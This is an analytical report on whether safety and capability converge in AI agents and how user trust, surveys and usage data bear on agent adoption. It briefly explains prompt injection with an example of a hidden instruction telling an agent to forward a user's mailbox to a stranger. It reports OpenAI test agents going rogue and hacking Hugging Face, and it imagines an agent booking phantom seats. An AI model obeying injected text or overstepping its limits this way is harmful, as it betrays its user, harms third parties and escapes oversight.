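# Are safety and capability becoming one property in AI products, and does user trust decide whether agents are adopted?

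## What does it mean to say that safety and capability are becoming one property?

An AI agent takes actions for its user as well as answering questions. It can send email, buy goods or change files, for example. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all offer agents. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that makes a mistake may already have spent the user's money. So some people who run AI companies argue that safety is part of how capable an agent is, and that the two are becoming one property. Others think that safety still costs something and that the market will not always pay for it.

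Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the argument at TED2025 on 11 April 2025, in conversation with Chris Anderson, the head of TED. In The Singju Post's transcript, Anderson describes trying to book a restaurant with Operator, an OpenAI agent that navigates websites. He was impressed, but stopped when it required his credit card. He asked Altman how OpenAI could release agents and still keep them from going too far.

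Altman granted that people would be slow to get comfortable with agents, as he had once been slow to type a card number into a website. He added that mistakes carry much higher stakes when an AI has access to a person's systems and information. He said safety and capability were "increasingly becoming one dimensional". "A good product is a safe product", he said, because nobody will use an agent without trusting it to leave their bank account and data alone. He said OpenAI was "gated" on its ability to make agents that people can trust. Windows Central's *Sam Altman predicts agentic AI "clicking around the Internet"* includes the bank-account remark in nearly the same words.

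Earlier in the interview, he had said he thought very smart models would become a commodity to some degree, and that they were already good enough for most of what most people want. He did not connect this to the argument, but it makes the argument stronger, because if many firms can sell good enough models, trust is one of the few things left to compete on.

However, "gated" and "one dimensional" are different claims. Suppose an agent could run a household's finances, but the household only lets it read the statements. Its usefulness is limited by whichever is smaller, what it can do or what its owners allow it to do, so more capability adds nothing until the owners allow more. This bottleneck makes safety and capability complements, but they are still two properties. If they lay on one dimension, a single number would measure both how able an agent is and how safe it is. Altman's reasoning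 about bank accounts supports the bottleneck, but it doesn't show that a single number could measure both.

### The terms, with one agent as the example

A woman might ask an agent to book her a train to her sister's wedding and give it access to her email and payment card. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists making travel arrangements and scheduling meetings among the things OpenAI says its newest agent can do.

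The agent's capability is how well it completes the tasks she gives it, such as finding a suitable train, paying, and putting the ticket in her mailbox. Its reliability is how consistently it does the same errand correctly, and how predictable and limited its failures are. If the train is full, for example, a reliable agent stops and tells her. An agent that finds a clever, cheap route one week and buys a ticket for the wrong day the next is capable but not reliable.

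User safety means that the product does not harm the person or firm using it. Here, that means the agent does not pay twice or wipe her mailbox. Third-party safety means that the product does not harm anyone else. An agent that reserved forty seats under invented names to make sure she got one might serve her perfectly well, but other passengers would find the train full.

A user's trust is her willingness to risk a loss if the agent acts badly, and she shows it by handing over her card. Trustworthiness is how far the agent deserves that trust, whatever she believes. She may trust a careless agent because nothing has gone wrong yet, or refuse a careful one because she read an alarming story. Altman's answer at TED conflates the two. He argues that nobody uses an agent they don't trust, so people want agents "that are really safe". The first claim is about users' beliefs, and the second is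 about the agent itself. The second follows from the first only if users can tell safe agents from unsafe ones.

Alignment is the degree to which a system does what its users and developers intend. If a user travelling to a ceremony asks for the cheapest train ticket, an aligned agent does not pick a train that arrives after the ceremony. Altman said at TED that part of alignment is doing what the user wants within very broad bounds that society sets.

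Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in a page, message or file and that an agent mistakes for its user's instructions. The ticket site might contain an instruction, invisible to human readers, for any visiting agent to forward the contents of the mailbox to a stranger. An agent that obeys may be highly capable, but the attacker is now using its abilities against its user.

Altman's two examples, the bank account and the data, both concern the user's safety. Anderson noticed that this left out harm to other people, and asked about somebody who sends an agent out to spread the message that a certain group of people is evil. Altman pointed to OpenAI's preparedness framework, the company's procedure for identifying and measuring the most dangerous kinds of capability and reducing the danger before a release. He did not appeal to users' trust, which would hardly have answered the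 question, since the person who launches such an agent is satisfied with it. So even in the conversation that produced the phrase, Altman relied on something other than a good product to address harm to outsiders.

### Pacing, and the older view of safety as a cost

Altman made a similar-sounding claim in September 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had gone rogue during testing and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. He told Axios that he now expected OpenAI to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety".

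This is a claim about the speed of development. Altman had described a customer who will not buy at TED, whereas here he described a developer who cannot responsibly go faster. Either could be true without the other. Companies might have to slow down even if no customer cared about safety, and customers might insist on safe agents while companies raced ahead with unreleased models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so customers could not have stopped them by refusing to buy. Pacing also assumes that safety and capability are two quantities that can move at different speeds. Altman implied the same when he wrote that month that no competitive pressure should "let capabilities get ahead of alignment and monitoring", as The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports.

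His language in 2026 is closer to an older view, that developers have to give something up to make a system safer. People in the field use the term "alignment tax" for what they give up, whether capability, money or time. A company might spend months on testing that it could have spent on a better model, or train a system to refuse some requests and find that it also refuses harmless ones. Researchers now run experiments to measure how large the tax is, and companies plan around it.

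Altman openly accepted the tax. According to The Free Press Journal, he said that monitoring and "safety cases" carry real costs and that pacing is worth them. Safety cases are the explicit arguments for safety that OpenAI now prepares before its most ambitious training runs. The same month, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case. Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* quotes him from that interview as ready to tell investors that a decision is "extremely against your financial interest right now".

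Two months later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September and cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without falling behind rivals. If OpenAI had expected customers to reward the pause, it would have had less need for an agreement with its competitors. This doesn't contradict what Altman said about bank accounts, because pausing frontier training is very different from a consumer choosing an agent, but it does narrow the range of cases in which safety and commercial success could be the same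 thing.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who say that safety and capability are becoming one property may mean that buyers pay for safety (the market claim), that work on one improves the other (the spillover claim), or that products always rank in the same order on both (the ranking claim). Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

The market claim is about demand. Good evidence for it would be buyers who pay more for the safer of two equally capable agents, or customers who leave a firm after an accident. Evidence against it would be customers who move to a less safe but more capable rival, or sales that don't change after widely known accidents. Opinion surveys are weaker evidence either way, because people can easily say they care about safety without acting on it.

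Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, advocates this claim. In *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, which the investment firm Sixth Street recorded in January 2026, she said that Anthropic's guardrails had driven demand, that business customers cited them as a reason for choosing its model Claude, and that competitors then had to offer guardrails too. In the magazine profile *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Kahn also credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win over big business.

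She is describing her own product. When the interviewer asked whether these customers were unusually cautious, she answered that Claude was also extremely powerful and had arguably been the strongest model for most of the past several years. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish how many of the customers came for the guardrails rather than the code it writes. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, had grown concerned during his years at OpenAI that market incentives, together with the ease of improving models by adding data and computing power, could instead undermine safety.

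Daniela Amodei has also qualified her own claim. In a conversation at Stanford's business school that McDowell (2026) introduced and published, she said that safety and revenue had been "100% in alignment" until pretty recently, because businesses dislike risk and do not want unpredictable models. She said that "the tension is about time" now, because capabilities grow so fast that the company needs longer to understand the dangers, while customers want the model at once. She saw safety and capability starting to diverge in 2026, which is almost the reverse of the convergence Altman saw in 2025.

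Some critics distrust the companies making this claim more than the claim itself. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer who posts as Ozzie accused OpenAI of sending conflicting messages, including that it cares a lot about safety and that it is making nothing dangerous. Commenters fairly complained that he had given no citations. Caution is still reasonable, since a company that sells agents benefits if the public believes the market already takes care of safety.

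The spillover claim is about engineering, and it could be true even if customers never noticed. To test it, a developer would train two copies of a model with the same data and computing power, do safety work on only one, and compare them on ordinary tasks. The claim gains support if the safer copy does as well or better, and it fails if the safer copy regularly does worse. Testing whether capability improves safety requires a separate experiment, in which a developer makes a model more capable and checks whether it also does less harm.

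Amodei also made this claim in the Sixth Street interview. Anthropic trains Claude on a written framework of principles, a method it calls constitutional AI. Earlier methods mostly rewarded or penalised single answers. She said the new method had, over time, made the model's answers more ethical and also increased its "overall intelligence and capability". Amodei is well placed to judge, but she gave no figures and called the available benchmarks pretty outdated, so her claim is better treated as a hypothesis.

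Altman's version of the argument at TED was that a company learns to build safe systems by releasing them and collecting feedback while the stakes are relatively low. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the newsletter critic thezvi, quotes a longer statement of the same reasoning from OpenAI, which says that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Whether this works depends on whether the next system will fail in the same ways as the current one. Double payments and lost files are frequent and visible, so a company can learn from them. But feedback on earlier models will not include failures that only a more capable model can cause.

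The ranking claim is the literal meaning of "one dimensional" and by far the strongest of the three. Supporting it would require ranking many agents by the share of tasks they complete, ranking them again by how rarely they do harm, and finding the same order both in normal use and under attack. Because Altman said "increasingly", the two rankings would also have to match more closely over time. A single pair of agents ranked in opposite orders would refute the claim that the rankings always match. For example, if agent A completes 90 of 100 errands and does damage in one, while agent B completes 96 and does damage in four, B is more capable but less safe. A looser claim, that the rankings usually agree, could survive many such pairs, but its defenders would have to say how much disagreement they allow.

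If testers count an errand as failed whenever the agent pays twice, the capability score already includes some user safety, so the safety and capability rankings will agree partly because of how they are scored. This overlap is perhaps the best reason to take Altman's phrase seriously for everyday errands, since nobody would call a booking that empties the account a good one. But it doesn't cover the forty phantom seats, because a tester who looked only at the woman's ticket would count that errand as a success. Agreement between successive generations of models is also weak evidence that the two properties are the same, because a company that spends more on both every year will improve both even if they are separate.

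OpenAI and Anthropic have each judged a more capable model to be less safe to release, which counts against the strict version. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI presented a new consumer agent one day after it had held back a more advanced model over safety concerns (CityNews, *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns*, 2026). In the Stanford conversation, Amodei said Anthropic had also kept its Mythos-class model from general release because of its potential for cyber warfare, although customers would all "love to use it".

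Neither model was on general sale, so the claim may still hold for products. But if the products on sale do rank the same way on safety and capability, that will be partly because companies removed the exceptions before release, and a less careful company could release models like them.

The market claim and the ranking claim are also hard to support together. The most convincing evidence that buyers value safety would be a buyer choosing a less capable agent that never touches the wrong file over a more capable one. If safety and capability always ranked products in the same order, no buyer could face that choice.

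## Why would trust decide whether an agent gets used?

Operator could find Chris Anderson a restaurant, and he stopped only when it required his credit card. An agent can do little without access of that kind. It cannot pay a bill without a means of payment, or answer mail it cannot open. But a card that pays the right bill can also pay the wrong one, so each time a user gives an agent more access, she increases both what it can do for her and what she can lose. She then has to judge whether the help is worth the risk. One can write that judgement as a sum:

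*net value = benefit − (chance of a harmful error × loss to the user) − cost of checking*

A user delegates a task if the net value of delegating it is above zero, and otherwise does it herself or leaves it undone. The benefit is what a run of the task is worth to her on average. Checking takes mostly her own time.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A shopkeeper has an agent that pays her suppliers, and each run saves her $10 worth of work. In one run out of 500, the agent pays a forged invoice and she loses $2,000. That loss averages $4 a run, so if she never checks the payments, she gains an average of $6 a run.

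Now suppose she believes the agent pays a forged invoice once in 100 runs. She expects to lose $20 a run for a benefit of $10, so she refuses to use it, even though the agent is as safe as before. If the developer makes it more capable and raises the benefit to $15, she still expects to be $5 worse off per run and still refuses.

She could instead check every invoice before the money leaves. Suppose this takes $7 of her time per run and catches 90% of the forgeries. If the agent errs once in 500 runs, the forgeries she misses cost an average of 40 cents a run and the net value is $2.60, so checking costs her more than it saves. But if she believes the agent errs once in 100 runs, checking turns an expected loss of $10 into an expected gain of $1, which gives her a reason to use the agent.

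Her bank might also agree to refund everything above $50. An unchecked run is then worth $9.90 to her, or $9.50 if she expects an error every 100 runs, so she delegates either way. The agent is no safer than before; the bank just bears the other $1,950 of each loss.

| Net value of one run | If she believes it errs once in 500 runs | If she believes it errs once in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | $6.00 | −$10.00 |
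| No checking, benefit raised to $15 | $11.00 | −$5.00 |
| Checking every run | $2.60 | $1.00 |
| No checking, loss capped at $50 | $9.90 | $9.50 |

With a $10 benefit and no refund, distrust leads to supervision before it leads to refusal. The shopkeeper should let the agent run unchecked if she thinks it errs less often than about once in 257 runs, check every run if she thinks the rate is between one in 257 and one in 67, and refuse to use it if she thinks the rate is higher. Counting users would therefore miss a good deal of distrust, since some of them may be checking every run.

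The sum is crude because it treats a $2,000 loss as exactly 200 times as important as a $10 benefit. Someone who could not pay her rent after losing $2,000 might reasonably refuse an agent with a positive net value.

Paying an invoice takes a few steps, but planning a trip may take fifty, and the chance of an error grows with each one. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, it has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of completing fifty steps without a mistake. The chance of a loss is lower than the remaining 39%, because most mistakes do no damage and a good agent repairs some of its own. Still, to keep harmful errors down to one in 500 fifty-step tasks, the agent could make one only about once in 25,000 steps. A developer who extends an agent to longer tasks without making each step safer therefore raises the expected loss along with the benefit, and users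 may be right to entrust less to the new version.

### Complements, but not one property

On a single run, benefit and risk offset each other. A user who expects to lose $20 a run would still delegate a task worth $25. So the formula does not support Altman's absolute claim that nobody will use an agent they fear might empty their bank account, because some people will if the reward is large enough.

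Safety and capability become complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, because the user can refuse to delegate. Leaving checking aside, a rise in the benefit from $10 to $15 is worth $5 a run to a shopkeeper who already delegates and nothing to one who still refuses. For the shopkeeper who refuses, lowering the error rate she expects from one in 100 to one in 500 is worth $6 a run if the benefit is $10, and $11 if it is $15. Altman was describing this bottleneck when he said OpenAI was "gated" on trust.

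Net value combines safety and capability in one number, as Altman's single dimension would, but two agents can have the same net value even when one is far more dangerous. An agent that brings a benefit of $10 and errs once in 500 runs is worth $6 a run. An agent that brings a benefit of $26 and errs once in 100 runs is also worth $6 a run, although it causes five times as many losses. Net value measures how much the user gains on average, and she can't tell from it how safe the agent is. It also omits other people's losses. For example, the shopkeeper may lose nothing if the agent sends a supplier's bank details to a stranger.

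Her decision depends on how often she thinks the agent makes errors. A developer can therefore win her over by making the agent safer and showing her the evidence, or by persuading her that it was already safe. She may not be able to tell from her own experience which has happened, because serious errors are rare. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the agent errs once in 500 runs or once in 100, and a friend reports 100 runs without trouble. The safer agent would manage that about 82% of the time, and the more dangerous one about 37% of the time, so she should now think it about 69% likely that she has the safer agent. This raises the expected value of an unchecked run from −$2 to about +$1, but there is still nearly one chance in three that she has the dangerous one. When errors are this rare, demand alone gives a developer a weak incentive to make the agent safer, because customers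 would take a long time to notice the difference.

### How closely trust follows the machine

Psychologists and engineers studied the same problem in cockpits and control rooms long before AI agents. Among the problems with automation that Parasuraman and Riley described in 1997 were misuse, when people rely on a machine too much, for example by failing to monitor it, and disuse, when they neglect a machine that would have helped them. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, connected both to trust that does not match what the machine can do. Its examples of overtrust include the pilots of an Airbus A320 who did not take over as the autopilot crashed the plane, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers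 and lost much of the benefit.

In the formula, overtrusting an agent means believing its error rate is lower than it really is, and distrusting it means believing the rate is higher. Altman's argument at TED was about customers who distrust the agent. The shipwreck is a case of overtrust, in which the customer is satisfied until the accident.

Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. They distinguished it from reliance, which is what the person does. They also quoted a more widely used definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in which trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. If trust is willingness, the claim that nobody uses an agent they don't trust is close to true by definition, because someone who gives an agent her credit card has shown that she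 is willing. The claim could be false if trust is an attitude, and Lee and See thought that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

Lee and See sorted the grounds for trust into performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A shopkeeper can see her agent's performance, but she can hardly inspect the process, and she has to take the developer's word for the purpose. They reported that trust with only one basis can be fragile. This may be a reason for developers to fear a single bad story about an agent, even if the story is weak evidence of its average error rate.

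A design that looks safe on paper can still lose users, or their attention, if it warns them too often. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often arise because designers ignore how rare the real danger is. In the invented example, suppose the agent pauses and warns the shopkeeper about 90% of forged invoices and 5% of genuine ones. If one invoice in 500 is forged, she gets about 28 false warnings for each true one. She may stop using the agent or, worse, keep it and approve everything without reading.

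Parasuraman and Riley also described the "abuse" of automation, in which designers and managers automate work without due regard for how it affects human performance. This limits the formula, which assumes that the same person decides to use the agent, watches it and bears the loss. An employee whose manager installs an agent may have to use it despite distrusting it.

### Seeing errors, having control and feeling capable

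Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms the human alternative. This is called algorithm aversion. In 2018 Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its results, even slightly. This suggests that developers of agents lose more trust from a visible mistake than the formula implies, and can win it back by giving users some control.

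But control can also win trust that the agent has not earned. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in the UK help build AI agents to represent their home energy preferences. He wrote a description of each person from a survey. In an interview of about an hour, each participant then corrected the description, tested the agent's answers and refined the description further. Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well.

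Fell then gave the participants and their agents the same new scenarios separately. Agreement ranged from nearly complete to nearly absent, depending on the person. The agents' answers were more alike than the people's, and no agent chose a neutral answer, although some people did. One scenario was about slowing the charging of electric cars when little renewable power was available. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the person against. Participants could not have noticed such a pattern because each saw only one agent.

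Fell called the process an "overtrust engine". He suggested that people had mostly seen tests that ended well, that they recognised themselves in fairly general descriptions, and that they wanted something they had helped make to succeed. The study had only 12 participants, too few to show how common this is, and no comparison group whose agents were made without their input. Fell acknowledged that some disagreement was to be expected, because people don't have fixed opinions on unfamiliar energy schemes. The agents only answered questions and never controlled anyone's heating. Still, the study is a plausible example of how a developer could make customers trust a product more by inviting them to personalise it, without making it serve them better.

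There is also evidence that people keep using AI they openly distrust. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. One woman asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. The chatbot replied several times that it was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much in other parts of her life. A medical student whose chatbot had invented a figure in its investment advice said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

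Beacock and colleagues, who worked at Google and a firm called Gemic, concluded that models based on trust do not suffice to explain how people use chatbots. Their evidence counts against the idea that an attitude of trust decides use on its own, but it fits the formula quite well, because the people they studied thought the benefit outweighed the harm from errors. Extending the finding to agents would be risky, because a chatbot user can usually discard a bad answer, whereas an agent may have sent money before its user notices a mistake. The researchers also recruited only daily users, so the sample excluded anyone who had given up after a bad error.

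The benefit in the study is also a belief. Participants reported feeling more capable, which the study distinguishes from being more capable. Users who overestimate the benefit may accept a risk they would refuse if they measured both the benefit and the risk.

People may also refuse an agent for reasons unrelated to error. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports two experiments, with 761 and 571 participants, about imagined situations at work. In the first, some participants read that they had asked ChatGPT for help with a client presentation, and others read that ChatGPT had offered help unasked. The unrequested help made people feel that their competence was in question. Those who felt this more strongly tended to be less willing to accept the help and to expect less of the tool. In the second experiment, it made no significant difference whether the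 AI only offered help or went ahead and provided it. Participants were reacting to written scenes, and people may get used to such offers in practice. But if the effect is real, even a perfectly safe agent could put users off by acting on its own initiative.

### What experienced users do

If trust limits use, people should hand over more control as they gain experience with an agent that mostly works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on this from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

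Experienced users also interrupted more often. People with around ten sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, experienced users still check the agent, but with less effort. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment that makes this easier to believe. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others.

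The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, read Anthropic's figures less favourably, saying experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the rate of interruption nearly doubled but more than nine turns in ten still ran uninterrupted. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Much of this is ordinary steering, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of whether users would catch a dangerous action in time.

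The figures have other weaknesses as evidence about trust. Anthropic noted that manual approval is the default, so some users may have taken time to find the setting they wanted. People who lost patience with the agent early would not have reached 750 sessions, so part of the rise may come from who stayed. Anthropic also pointed out that users can test software before they release it. In law, medicine or finance, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it, so trust may grow more slowly.

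Anthropic also measured how long the agent worked before stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was steady even when new models came out, whereas one might expect jumps if capability were the only limit. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, which it called a "deployment overhang". This is some of the better evidence that something other than capability limits the use of agents.

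Users may have been taking on larger projects, and the product was also improving, so this evidence does not prove that trust is what's missing. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The Decoder added that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and OpenAI were also arguing that AI models can do more than people ask of them. Companies that sell agents have an interest in saying that customers are too cautious.

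Outside Claude Code, Anthropic looked at nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved, though Anthropic thought the true share might be lower because its classifier tended to overcount human involvement. This roughly fits the formula, which implies that people delegate first where errors are easy to undo. But human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67% of actions) than for the simplest (87%). Checking each step becomes impractical when there are many, so long tasks, where errors compound, may get less supervision than short ones.

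Users' knowledge of the subject seems to matter too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts may get more from the agent and check its work with less effort, and either would make delegating more worthwhile. The comparison is a little circular, however, because Anthropic judged expertise partly by how precisely people gave instructions and what they asked the agent to verify.

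Developers' own accounts of how they supervise agents are less reassuring. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action, such as running commands or reading files, without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which was not a statistically significant difference. An agent can delete data or expose a password while writing flawless code, so reviewing the code would not reveal the damage.

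Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. This fits the formula, since a person who thinks errors are rare has more reason to delegate and less reason to check. Another result is harder to reconcile with it. Among developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The most likely explanation is that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowing about a danger apparently does not always make people review actions more closely.

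Developers also didn't vary their trust much with the task. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the autonomy they gave, and differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Most of the rest was unexplained, and may include individual preferences for particular tasks. If developers were weighing the loss from each kind of error, the type of work would probably matter more. Lee and See would call this pattern a lack of specificity, in which a person trusts or distrusts a whole system instead of judging its functions separately.

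Checking agents was also hard work. Although 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten kinds of supervision very or extremely demanding. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to grant agents more autonomy, developers wanted reliability, but in more than half of the responses they also asked for agents whose actions were bounded, observable or reversible. Bounds and reversibility reduce what a user can lose, and observable actions are easier to check. An agent's maker could provide all three without making the agent less likely to err.

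## Do people who say they distrust agents use them anyway?

Developers who use coding agents have already decided to let an agent act for them. Most of the public has not, and the evidence about them comes mainly from opinion surveys. Many of the companies that pay for these surveys sell fraud prevention, identity checks or payment services. They gain if banks and shops believe that customers are nervous, which may influence the survey questions, though the answers could still be accurate.

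### What people say they would allow

SEON, which sells fraud prevention, surveyed 2,026 US adults online in October 2026. The Paypers reports that 68% used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task, but 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their card details for a purchase they had requested. 15% would share financial information with an agent, and 32% would share nothing. Gen Z were more likely to be uncomfortable about the card (47%) than Millennials (34%), but less likely than Baby Boomers (65%).

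*The Money Prompt*, from PYMNTS, which publishes research on the payments industry, covers 31,447 survey responses in 13 waves from September 2025 to September 2026. The share of respondents interested in letting AI manage their money directly fell from 20% in the first three waves to 16% in the last three. If the waves were similar in size and everyone answered the question, each figure rests on about 7,000 answers, so the fall is too large to explain by chance. AI models improved a great deal during that year, so interest should have risen if people had been holding back only because AI wasn't good enough. However, the mix of respondents may have changed, and by the summer people were also reading about agents that had broken into other companies' systems.

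Some of these consumers used AI to manage money, and four in ten of those who did said it had fully or mostly replaced what they did before. PYMNTS says that consumers increasingly connect assistants to their bank and card accounts. But an assistant can have permission to read an account and explain its fees without having permission to move money.

European consumers were even more cautious. Signicat, which sells digital identity and fraud prevention, commissioned a survey of 4,050 consumers in nine European markets in August 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Banks prepare for AI agents, but consumers hesitate to hand over control*, 57% trusted what chat assistants produce, but only 6% would let AI open a savings account from start to finish. Experience with digital services didn't seem to make people more comfortable. In Norway, where Signicat says the preference for digital ID is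 the strongest in Europe, 79% were uncomfortable with AI opening a financial product for them.

Thales, a technology group that sells identity and security products, got similar answers from 14,300 consumers in several countries for its Digital Trust Index 2026. Playtech's *Meta și OpenAI vor ca agenții AI să-ți gestioneze viața digitală* reports that 7% would let an AI helper move money between their bank accounts, while 34% would let it cancel unused subscriptions. The title of Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* sums up the result of a July 2026 survey of US adults by academics at Rutgers and Northeastern, who don't sell identity or security products.

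However, 74% of consumers surveyed by Accenture, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them. The survey covered more than 25,000 consumers in 16 countries, TechRadar's *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* reports.

### Why the answers differ so much

The best-friend question measures relative trust, so the 74% includes anyone who rates an agent three out of ten as a shopper and her friend two, even if she would never hand her card to either. Accenture also asked how much authority people would give an agent, and the shares were much lower. About 32% would let an agent make the final choice before payment, within limits such as a budget, and 9% would let it buy without their approval. The share who "trust" an agent to shop could therefore be 74%, 32% or 9%, depending on the question.

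Much of the variation depends on who makes the final decision. Signicat found that 6% of people would let AI handle a savings account application entirely, but 20% were comfortable with AI applying when it included those who wanted to give final approval. PYMNTS also asked about approval in *Giving AI Credit*, a survey of 2,304 US consumers in August and September 2026, produced with Thredd, a card payment processor.

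| What the agent would do | Share willing | Survey | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare credit offers | 63% | PYMNTS and Thredd | PYMNTS |
| Submit a credit application after the user approves it | 49% | PYMNTS and Thredd | PYMNTS |
| Compare options for a financial product | 44% | Signicat | Biometric Update |
| Cancel unused subscriptions | 34% | Thales | Playtech |
| Choose a purchase within set limits, before payment | 32% | Accenture | TechRadar |
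| Manage money directly | 16% | PYMNTS | PYMNTS |
| Sign an application | 14% | Signicat | Biometric Update |
| Read and answer email | 13% | Thales | Playtech |
| Rebook travel | 11% | Thales | Playtech |
| Buy without approval | 9% | Accenture | TechRadar |
| Move money between bank accounts | 7% | Thales | Playtech |
| Open a savings account from start to finish | 6% | Signicat | Biometric Update |

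The questions, countries and samples differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. The overall order still fits the idea that people weigh what they could lose and whether they could stop it. Money sent in a wrong transfer may be lost for good, whereas a subscription is easy to restart.

Wording can't explain everything, though. Nearly half of the Americans in the Thredd survey would let an agent submit a credit application with their approval, but only 15% of the Europeans in Signicat's survey were comfortable with AI applying for a loan, with or without approval. The two questions are nearly the same. Americans may be more willing, one survey may have reached keener people, or it may be easier to say you "would let" an agent do something than that you are "comfortable" with it.

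The word "agent" is also ambiguous. SEON's 68% is hard to believe if it refers to software that takes actions. Only 19% of Signicat's respondents said they knew of AI that could act for them, while 40% used a chat assistant every day. *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (Veleonis, 2026) reports that 60% of 1,566 registered US voters surveyed said they used AI tools of any kind rarely or never. Veleonis, a political consultancy, and the pollster co/efficient ran that survey by text message and landline in May 2026. SEON surveyed people online five months later, and AI use was growing, but those differences hardly explain the gap. Most likely, many of SEON's respondents counted chatbots as agents. If so, comparing the 68% who use agents with the 50% who worry about their cards partly means comparing two kinds of product.

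SEON and Signicat also asked what would make people more comfortable. Half of SEON's respondents named human support when something goes wrong, 42% the ability to reverse mistakes and 39% strong identity verification. Signicat's respondents most often chose final approval (39%) and the ability to override the AI at any point (32%). Identity checks, which both companies sell, did not come first in either survey, which makes the results more credible. About a quarter in each survey (23% and 26%) said nothing would help. If they meant it, no safety feature will win them over, but people have said the same about many technologies they later used.

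### What distrust looks like during use

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use an agent, rather than asking them to imagine one at work, as in a survey. The participants were new to agents, though most used chatbots often. Each tried two tasks with Operator or Manus, another general-purpose agent, while thinking aloud in an hour-long video session. The tasks included planning a three-day holiday and making slides for a talk.

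Participants mostly showed distrust by holding something back. One did not want to give the agent a Google account login. Another would plan a trip by hand first and then compare, and wanted "a pause button if it's going off the rails". A third lost confidence because the agent had planned accommodation without asking whether to look for one bed or two. This participant doubted that the agent knew what to look for, which concerns its capability as much as its safety.

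The same people liked the agents. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, average scores for each combination of agent and task ranged from about 70 to 91. Shome and colleagues thought both the praise and the distrust were genuine, and that novelty may have contributed to the praise. They had also chosen tasks they knew the agents could do.

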